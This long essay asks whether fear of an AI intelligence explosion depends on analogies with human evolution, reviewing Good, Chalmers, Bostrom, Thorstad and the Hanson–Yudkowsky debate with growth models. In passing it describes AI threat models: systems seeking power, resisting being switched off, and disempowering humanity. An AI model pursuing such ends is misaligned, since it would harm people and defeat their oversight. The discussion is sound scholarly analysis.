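# Does the Case for Fearing an Intelligence Explosion Rest on the Analogy with Human Evolution?

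## What an intelligence explosion is, and what would make an argument for it central

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, each gain makes further gains come faster, and machines end up far more capable than humans. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, in an argument about machines that design better machines. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, but economists and the companies that build AI now work on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes it as an acceleration that squeezes years of AI advances into months or less.

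Writers who fear an intelligence explosion often point to human evolution. In a few million years, natural selection turned an ape into a species that builds cities and rockets, which some writers take as a warning that AI ability could climb very quickly. Humans also do not spend their lives trying to leave as many descendants as possible, which some take as a warning that an AI trained for one purpose may end up pursuing another. Critics reply that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning, and a few add that the fear of an intelligence explosion never depended on the comparison.

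### What counts as an explosion

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) apply it whenever a feedback loop makes AI progress very fast, and they concede that any exact threshold would be fairly arbitrary. Under their definition, a single speed-up when AI replaces human researchers could count, even if the pace then held steady. Most of the dispute about evolution concerns an intermediate case, in which progress keeps getting faster until machines are far more capable than people, but their capabilities never become infinite.

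A short equation shows what that requires. Let A stand for AI capability, and suppose it improves at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If r is exactly 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the feedback is real but the percentage shrinks as capability rises. If r is above 1, the percentage itself keeps growing, and the curve heads for infinity at a definite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from this equation, doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen, and shows that other equations give growth faster than any exponential with no such date. So a loop in which AI helps to build AI, which already exists, does not settle the matter. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "Positive feedback does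 not imply runaway growth": shortages of computing power, data or time for experiments can hold the process back.

AI could surpass humans and then stall, without an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes "AI+", a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, from "AI++", a machine at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. AI could also surpass humans at only one task. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago without causing an explosion, because skill at chess does not help anyone write a better chess program.

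Rapid economic growth is a separate hypothesis too. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains how it would work. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more people. If AI could do human work, the economy could also use its output to add workers, and standard growth models then predict that growth would accelerate. This doesn't require the AI workers to be smarter than people. The reverse can also happen. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI gets rapidly better at the narrow job of improving algorithms while the broader skills that the economy pays for lag behind.

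A discontinuity is a jump in capability far larger than earlier progress would lead one to expect. An intelligence explosion need not include one. If capability doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in just under seven, progress is accelerating, but anyone who had plotted the first few doublings could have predicted the next. A discontinuity could also come from one lucky discovery by human researchers, without any feedback. "Takeoff" covers the whole period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether fast or slow, smooth or sudden.

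### Two claims inside one fear

None of this is frightening yet. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible results of an explosion, alongside an end to the human race, and he treats the question of which to expect as one about how intelligence relates to values. People who fear an explosion are therefore making two claims. They think that AI capability will rise very fast, and they think that the resulting systems will not want what we want. ("Want" is shorthand: it refers to the outcomes that a system's behaviour reliably works towards, and implies nothing about feelings.)

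Each claim can be true without the other. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists them as separate premises and adds two more, that misaligned systems will seek power and that they will succeed in permanently disempowering humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith identifies the basic worry as powerful agents with problematic objectives. He disagrees with people who consider a sudden takeoff essential to that worry. Agents with bad goals would still be dangerous if they gained great power slowly.

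Speed removes the chance to correct mistakes. Forethought points out that if each new model is a much bigger step than the last, society loses the opportunity to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Speed also raises a fear that doesn't depend on AI having the wrong goals, so an argument from evolution about goals has no bearing on it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state or company with a sudden lead could escape every existing check on its power, and perfectly obedient AI would help it do so.

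### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that their offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Over many generations, the traits that help individuals reproduce become common, without any foresight guiding the process. Biologists measure success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

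Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A long list of adjustable numbers determines what output a neural network gives for any input. The training software runs the network on some examples and measures the error. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the error, moves every number a little in the direction that lowers it, and starts again. In symbols, each step replaces the list θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each number, and η sets the size of the step.

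Evolution and machine learning are fairly similar mathematically. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that one formula describes both. In that formula, the change at each step is the rescaled slope of performance, plus a bias and random noise. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, proves that ordinary gradient descent with a particular kind of added noise is a valid simulation of evolution in an asexual population. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, becomes a valid simulation only after Grimmer alters the part that carries momentum from one step to the next.

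Frank says explicitly that the formula is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It holds whether improvement is fast or slow, and whatever the creature or network ends up pursuing, so we cannot use it to predict how fast AI will improve or what goals AI will pursue.

Natural selection and gradient descent also change different things. Natural selection changes genomes, which build brains that then spend a lifetime learning things the genomes do not contain. Gradient descent directly changes the network that produces the behavior. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, relies heavily on this difference. It argues that natural selection may have failed to produce people devoted to spreading their genes because no genome could specify so abstract an aim, and that developers who adjust a network directly do not face that obstacle. This objection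 matters most for arguments about goals. Arguments about pace often compare natural selection to AI research as a whole, in which people (and lately AI systems) search for better designs, so a mismatch with gradient descent weakens them less.

### Four uses of evolution

The existence use is the most modest. It argues that human-level intelligence can be made because evolution made it. In Chalmers's version, a process without forethought produced human minds, so engineers with forethought should be able to do it faster. Chalmers allows that evolution might have needed enormous luck. Even if it needed none, the argument establishes only that making such intelligence is possible.

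In the returns use, the human lineage serves as evidence of how much intelligence a given amount of improvement effort yields. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans can do vastly more than three times as much. Someone who accepts this evidence will expect a modest further improvement, this time in a machine, to add a great deal of capability too.

The jump use concerns timing. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time, so AI may do something similar. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split some six or seven million years ago, which is about one per cent of the time since animals first appeared, and farming, writing and spaceflight all came within roughly the last ten thousand years. The returns use relies on the same comparison with apes, but it is a separate claim. Improvement could take little effort and still arrive smoothly, in which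 case the returns use would be right and the forecast of a jump wrong.

The goals use concerns an AI's motives rather than its abilities. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they want other things, so a trained AI may not want what its developers trained it for. The wiki page *Evolution*, a short list of the ways people bring evolution into debates about AI risk, gives the example of humans eating candy. A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to nourishing food. People still have that liking, but eating candy does little to help them pass on their genes.

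The existence, returns and jump uses of the analogy all support the claim about capability, while only the goals use supports the claim about what AI will want. Showing that chimpanzees are a bad guide to the speed of AI progress therefore doesn't weaken the candy example as an argument about AI's goals, and objections to the candy example don't weaken the argument about capability.

### What "central" could mean

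People who fear an intelligence explosion do not all make the same argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that critics of AI development offer no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites them. Whether the analogy with human evolution is central must therefore be judged separately for each text, and "central" can mean at least three things.

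"Central" can mean prominent. *The Standard Analogy* is a comic dialogue in which a pessimist called Doomimir promises empirical evidence that current methods of aligning AI will fail, then cites the evolution of human intelligence. His opponent, Simplicia, is disappointed because she had hoped for evidence about AI. The joke works only because readers have met the comparison so often. Prominence is easy to check, but it is little evidence that the case rests on the analogy, since an author may lead with evolution simply because people remember it.

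A premise can be central in the sense of being logically necessary, so that the conclusion no longer follows without it. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* denies that evolution is necessary in this sense, writing that the real argument "makes no reference to evolution". That argument is that getting a complicated system to a low error does not reveal how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this, perhaps the central example. At least some versions of the claim about capability don't need evolution either. Chan and colleagues use data on AI research, with no evolutionary premise, to argue that an explosion is possible.

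The remaining sense of "central" is evidential weight, meaning how much of the reason for believing the conclusion comes from evolution. The commenter's reply doesn't settle whether evolution is central in this sense. An abstract principle may make sense without an example and still be hard to believe without one. If evolution is the best example available, it may provide most of the reason to believe the principle.

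### The removal test

One way to tell these senses apart is to remove the evolutionary premise from an argument, keep the other premises, and see what still follows and with what confidence. In a deductive argument, the conclusion either still follows or it does not. Most arguments about AI accumulate evidence instead, and for those it helps to think in odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, a reader gives odds of 1:3 (a probability of 25 per cent) that AI capability will rise explosively. The reader judges the evidence from evolution to be three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which multiplies the odds by 3. All the other evidence together multiplies them by 4.

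| Evidence counted (invented figures) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:3 | 25% |
| Evolution only | 1:1 | 50% |
| Everything except evolution | 4:3 | 57% |
| Everything | 4:1 | 80% |

With all the evidence counted, the reader is 80 per cent confident in the claim. Without the evidence from evolution, that falls to 57 per cent. The evidence from evolution therefore matters a lot to this reader, but it isn't necessary, because the claim remains more likely than not without it. Removing it also gives the reader no reason to think the claim is false. If it had been the only evidence, removing it would have returned the reader's confidence to the starting 25 per cent and no lower.

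The claim about goals needs a test of its own, with its own numbers, and the result may be quite different.

The multiplication assumes that the lines of evidence are independent, and they may not be. Suppose part of the "other" evidence is an expert's hunch that small improvements in design bring large gains in intelligence, and the expert formed that hunch by thinking about humans and chimpanzees. Removing evolution should then weaken the hunch too. If the other evidence now multiplies the odds by only 2, the reader ends up at 2:3, or 40 per cent, and a claim that seemed to survive the test has become less likely than not. Overlap can also make evolution matter less. If the other evidence already shows most of what evolution shows, evolution might multiply the odds by only 1.5 when the reader adds it last. The full case would then stand at 2:1, or 67 per cent, and removing evolution would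 lower that by only ten percentage points.

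## Good, Chalmers and Bostrom: the argument from machines that design machines

Good (1965) made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper about memory, language and the brain. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

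Much of this is true by definition. Any machine that fits Good's description is better than humans at designing machines. If humans designed it, it can therefore design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. But the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the first such machine, that the machine will use its design ability, or that each improvement will be large enough to keep the process going.

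Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network, and he guessed that it would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Someone had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure, which is the nearest he came to a claim about returns. He also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, but he didn't discuss whether the improvements might get smaller.

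The paper mentions evolution three times, always in passing and never in the argument for an explosion. In the most substantial mention, Good advises designers to study the brain's anatomy because the brain probably contains few useless leftovers of its evolutionary history. He also predicted that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. His reason was that a baby's early grasp of the world impressed him more than anything the child learns later. He didn't mention how quickly humans had pulled away from other apes, so his prediction only resembles the jump use of evolution.

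So Good's case for rapid gains in capability doesn't depend on evolution, and he makes no evolutionary argument about goals. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give machines the aim of serving people, but he didn't argue that doing so would be difficult. He began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

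The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did appeal to evolution in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he quoted Good and called the evolutionary past the best analogy he could see for what would come next. Other animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, but humans can solve them thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman machines to bring another speed-up of that kind. The comparison makes the idea vivid, but the reason to expect machines to keep producing better machines still comes from Good's argument.

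### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers broke the argument into steps that a critic could attack separately. The steps are that people will build AI of at least human level, that they will soon extend it to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. By "soon" he meant within decades, and he allowed centuries for the step to human level. He added the condition that nothing, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

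Chalmers uses evolution mainly to support the step to human-level AI. He also argues for that step on the grounds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as human-level AI. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" behind this one because of doubts about luck and complexity, and noted that one sound argument for the step is enough.

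Giving evolution a smaller role creates a problem at the next step, from AI to AI+. Here Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, he points out, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. A reader who accepts only the simulation argument therefore has a reason to expect AI, but no direct reason to expect AI+. Chalmers answers that simulated brains could run faster, and that experimenting on them would help researchers find an extendible method. The gap matters less now than it did in 2010, because machine learning has become the standard way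 to build AI.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G stand for a system's intelligence and G′ for the highest intelligence that it is able to build. According to the thesis, if one system has 1.1 times the G of another, it has at least 1.1 times the G′ too. Now suppose that people can build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is more than 1. That machine can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and so on, so that after n generations

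Gₙ ≥ δⁿG₀

where G₀ is human intelligence. If δ is 1.1, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as we are.

Chalmers considers this thesis the most promising part of the argument to attack. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21 per cent above where it started. He also admits that the argument depends on how we measure intelligence, because a process that grows without slowing on one scale can flatten out on a logarithmic one.

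Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing people. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had an education and earlier mathematics to build on, and a comparison between two people at one date doesn't show that improvements stay as easy to find after someone has made the first few dozen. But the comparison doesn't depend on how humans evolved, so objections to the evolutionary analogy don't apply to it.

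Evolution plays one small part here. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence, but he could drop that remark and still say that physics gives little reason to think the human brain is near a limit. His claim that the last step will be quick depends on hardware getting faster. Suppose that every machine spends two years of its own subjective time designing a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on to an outside observer, so infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before then.

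Removing the appeal to evolution from Chalmers's argument about capability lowers confidence in the step to human-level AI but does not affect the proportionality thesis, which is the argument's weakest part.

Chalmers has a separate worry about goals. He leans towards David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent it is, though he takes seriously Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Hume was right, greater intelligence won't correct bad values. Chalmers also says that AI bred by artificial evolution would be unlikely to defer to humans, because the process would have selected it for its own reproduction. This is almost the opposite of the usual warning about goals drawn from human evolution, which is that humans don't pursue what natural selection rewarded. Chalmers's Humean worry doesn't depend on his remark about artificial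 evolution.

### How much one lucky planet can show

We can safely cite evolution as proof that human-level intelligence is possible, but Chalmers also inferred from it that people should be able to build such intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why the second conclusion doesn't follow.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may tell us very little about how hard it was to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who is around to think about the matter lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

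How much we can learn from it depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads. If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. That favours tails by 100 to 1 before you look at your room number, so afterwards the odds are even.

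The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. But it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from the mere fact that we evolved whether intelligence evolves easily, so we have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

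Complex learning evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and they can use tools. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lineages separated from ours roughly 300 million and 100 million years ago. Our existence didn't require octopuses to become clever, so the selection effect can't explain away their intelligence. But the wormlike ancestor may have had some rare and crucial feature that all its descendants inherited, and no other living lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

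The timing of evolution provides another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson illustrated with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the successes. In one success that Hanson gives, the times from shortest to longest were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable, but nobody could tell from these times which of the others normally takes an hour and which takes a hundred.

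A single lock shows why. If it takes ten hours to open on average, about one attempt in ten succeeds within an hour, and those successful attempts take 29.5 minutes on average. If it takes a hundred hours, only about one attempt in a hundred succeeds within an hour, but the average successful time is almost exactly 30 minutes. Making an already hard lock harder therefore reduces the number of successes but barely changes how long they take. When n hard locks are all opened within the hour, each takes about the same time on average, and about that much time is left at the end.

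For the evolution of intelligence, the "hour" is the period during which Earth can support life, about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole period. If intelligence requires n hard steps, then among planets where it evolves, the proportion where it does so with at least 1.1 billion years to spare is (1 − 1.1/5.5)ⁿ, or 0.8ⁿ.

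| Number of hard steps | Successful planets finishing at least 1.1 billion years early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Earth's history is therefore compatible with a handful of hard steps, but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, because hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart.

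This rescues part of the argument. Our ancestors did not need a long series of flukes to get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence. But the method limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same record as one with a chance of one in a hundred, and we can't rule out that such a step occurred between apes and humans. The method also doesn't show how much each improvement in the hominid brain increased intelligence, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

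Shulman and Bostrom also consider rerunning evolution on computers. They estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. If computers kept improving at their past rate, another century would add about fifteen powers of ten, only enough to reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom don't know whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

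They therefore fall back on the looser claim that if evolution solved the problem without much luck, it can't be too difficult for clever engineers. This claim needs a separate reason for confidence in engineers, and they come close to running the removal test themselves when they say that anyone confident enough that programmers will find clever new methods doesn't need the evolutionary argument. Their paper is about whether human-level AI is feasible, so even if the evolutionary argument succeeded completely, it would not show that an explosion will follow.

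### Bostrom's rate of improvement

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with what happens after that point. He writes the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires. The equation is close to a definition, since some value of recalcitrance will fit any rate of improvement we observe. Bostrom's forecast comes from how he expects the two quantities to change.

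He expects optimisation power to rise sharply once the system becomes good enough to do much of the design work itself. With constant recalcitrance, and with the system supplying effort in proportion to its intelligence, the growth is exponential. Falling recalcitrance has a more dramatic effect. Suppose that outside researchers put in a constant effort c, and that the system's intelligence I doubles every 18 months. Then the rate of improvement is gI for some constant g, and recalcitrance must equal c/(gI), so it falls as intelligence rises. Now let the system add effort of its own, equal to I. The rate becomes

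dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ c/(gI) = gI(1 + I/c)

As I grows large, this behaves like the case in the last section where r is 2. Once the machine contributes as much as all the outside researchers combined, intelligence in the model reaches infinity in exactly 18 months, the time a single doubling used to take.

The 18-month doubling in that calculation comes from the history of computing, not from human evolution. Bostrom does discuss evolution elsewhere in the book. In the preface, he writes that a modest advantage in general intelligence gave humans language, technology and their dominant position on the planet. This is the returns use, but he adds that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last, which suggests that brains were not the whole explanation. When he discusses how people might reach human-level AI, he repeats the existence argument along with the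 warning about selection effects.

A biological comparison also affects Bostrom's view of recalcitrance. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, he suggests that people exaggerate the distance between a village idiot and Einstein because they compare humans only with other humans. The two are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI that had climbed slowly to the village idiot's level might pass Einstein very soon afterwards. If we remove evolution from Bostrom's case, we should discount this argument too, because the distances on that scale come from an impression of how far apart animal minds are. The feedback in design effort would still give us good reason to expect progress to speed up, but we would have less reason to expect the low recalcitrance around the human level that a very fast takeoff needs.

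The case about goals does not depend on the analogy with human evolution. It relies on two claims, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom mentions evolution as a contrast when he introduces these ideas. He says an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food and injury because it had evolved, whereas an AI need not share even those concerns.

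### Thorstad and diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the argument's assumption that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt: a claim this strong needs strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single slow part of the research process can hold up the rest, physics sets limits, and past improvements in computing have brought less than proportionate gains in intelligence.

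His main example of ideas becoming harder to find is Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, however, because the number of researchers may grow. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes one and a half times as much research as the doubling before. If AI does the research, and each doubling of its capability also doubles the amount of research it can do in a given time, then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. It would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues similarly that the growth of whole economies can accelerate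 despite strongly diminishing returns to innovation.

By this standard, the Moore's law figures are less damaging than they look. An 18-fold rise over about twenty doublings means that each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research effort than the previous one. Thorstad can fairly reply that this calculation assumes that AI researchers will multiply as fast as chip components and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chip factories, will slow them down. He also presents diminishing returns as one of five reasons, not as decisive, and wants proponents to show why the growth should overcome them. Attempts to measure the returns directly are covered in the later section on automated AI research.

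Thorstad's other reply is that growth in hardware is not the same as growth in intelligence. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he rejects Bostrom's assumption that intelligence has been doubling every 18 months. Hardware improved at about that pace, but he argues that it yielded less and less intelligence over fifty years, so recalcitrance was rising, while Bostrom's example requires it to fall. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains in the programs' ratings.

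As Chalmers warned, much depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. An advantage of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one, so a program whose rating climbs steadily is multiplying its odds against any fixed opponent. Whether that progress is slow or explosive depends on what extra playing strength is worth, and the same uncertainty affects claims about intelligence in general. It weakens Bostrom's argument at least as much as Thorstad's, because an 18-month doubling of intelligence has no definite meaning unless the quantity that doubles is specified.

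None of Thorstad's five reasons concerns human evolution. Nor does the computer scientist Drew McDermott's objection, in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each improvement, so the disagreement returns to whether the proportionality thesis is true. One contributor, Arkady Plotnitsky, objected to the evolutionary argument because evolution may be too complex to reproduce, but he made the same objection to simulating brains. Chalmers later expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

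## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008: which history predicts the pace of AI

The dispute over diminishing returns would be easier to settle if something like an intelligence explosion had happened before. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about which past events, if any, are similar enough to serve as precedents. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person follow-up debate in 2011.

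Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most over whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky called such a leap "FOOM", meaning that one AI would, within weeks or hours, become far smarter than anything else. Hanson accepted that growth might become extremely fast, but he doubted that it would be "local", with one project racing far ahead of the rest of the world.

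### A history of optimisers

Yudkowsky saw the history of life as a series of optimisation processes, which reliably produce things that would almost never come about by chance. Engineering is one example, since engineers produce working cars every day, while car parts jumbled at random would hardly ever form something that moves. Natural selection is another, since it produces animals.

Before life there was no such process. A star that burned for longer than its neighbours did not make later stars burn longer. The process began with the first molecule that could copy itself. Some copies contained errors, a few errors produced better copiers, and those were copied with further errors. Natural selection eventually produced cats, but cats did not make natural selection more effective. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception, because it let selection combine useful genes from different parents.

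Brains are optimisers too, but for most of their history they had little lasting effect. Whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass on what they learn through speech and writing, so their knowledge accumulates. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design. Science and specialised professions have made human thought more productive, though the brain itself has stayed much the same.

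In each of these periods, an optimiser improved other things while staying almost unchanged itself. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI would also improve itself. If it invented a better way to store memories, it could install that method in itself and use its improved memory to look for the next improvement. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Total earnings grow linearly if the investor spends the interest but compound if the investor reinvests it, as in the case from the first section where r is 1. Yudkowsky didn't think any equation this simple would describe a real AI, which he expected to improve in irregular bursts.

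He also recognised that the gains from a closed loop can dwindle to nothing. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, but later gains shrink so quickly that the total never passes 25 per cent. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller, but its improvements soon stopped leading to new ones.

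The outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average. Yudkowsky compared this number to the average number of atoms that each splitting atom causes to split in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, in 1942, that average was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

### Growth modes

Hanson measured history by population and resource use. He saw long periods of steady growth, separated by a few sudden jumps to a much faster rate. The table gives the dates and forecast he gave in the debate, along with rounded doubling times for past economies from his other work on growth.

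| Growth mode | Began | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | About 1,000 years |
| Industry | About 200 years ago | About 15 years |
| Next mode (forecast) | Probably within a century | A week to a month |

Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most, based on the size of earlier jumps in the growth rate. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and another jump of that size would cut today's doubling time to about three weeks. Industry made growth about 70 times faster, and a repeat of that would cut it to nearly three months. The forecast is loose because there are so few jumps to learn from, and Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue.

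In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions. Hanson's future is gradual only in the sense that many firms and countries would take part in it. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and if AI research were driving it, that growth would be an intelligence explosion under the broad definition that Davidson and colleagues use.

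Hanson argued that how far a leader gets ahead depends on how easily others can copy its improvements. When our ancestors acquired better brains, chimpanzees could not copy the improvement, because genes rarely pass between species, so humans took a vast lead. People who lived near the first farmers or the first factories could copy them, so the leaders gained much less. Hanson thought that AI projects would leak ideas as other businesses do. He, too, appealed to human evolution, but to explain who gets ahead rather than how fast intelligence can grow.

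Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to a dominant position. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse does very little to improve the mind that designs the next mouse. He thought the outcome might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

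Yudkowsky based his own argument for a local explosion on the state of AI in 2008. Researchers built their programs on incompatible designs, and almost nobody transferred what one program had learned to another. An AI's improvements to itself would therefore tend not to spread to other AIs. Hanson asked readers to imagine that developers followed common standards and shared most of their material, and that AI improved mainly by accumulating knowledge. The industry as a whole might then grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind.

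### Checking the optimisers against the record

Hanson tried to draw a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's history. He reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. The record doesn't fit this well. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, Hanson thought that perhaps two belonged to the second group and none to the first. He also thought the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had all raised growth rates by similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with growing crops.

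Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky gave the example of a new kind of wolf that uses 10 per cent more energy to be 20 per cent better at hunting. It may replace the old kind, and because the supply of rabbits is fixed, the number of wolves may fall even though evolution has produced a better hunter. He also denied having claimed that only changes to the optimiser matter, since some ordinary inventions, such as farming, have enormous effects by making many other inventions possible.

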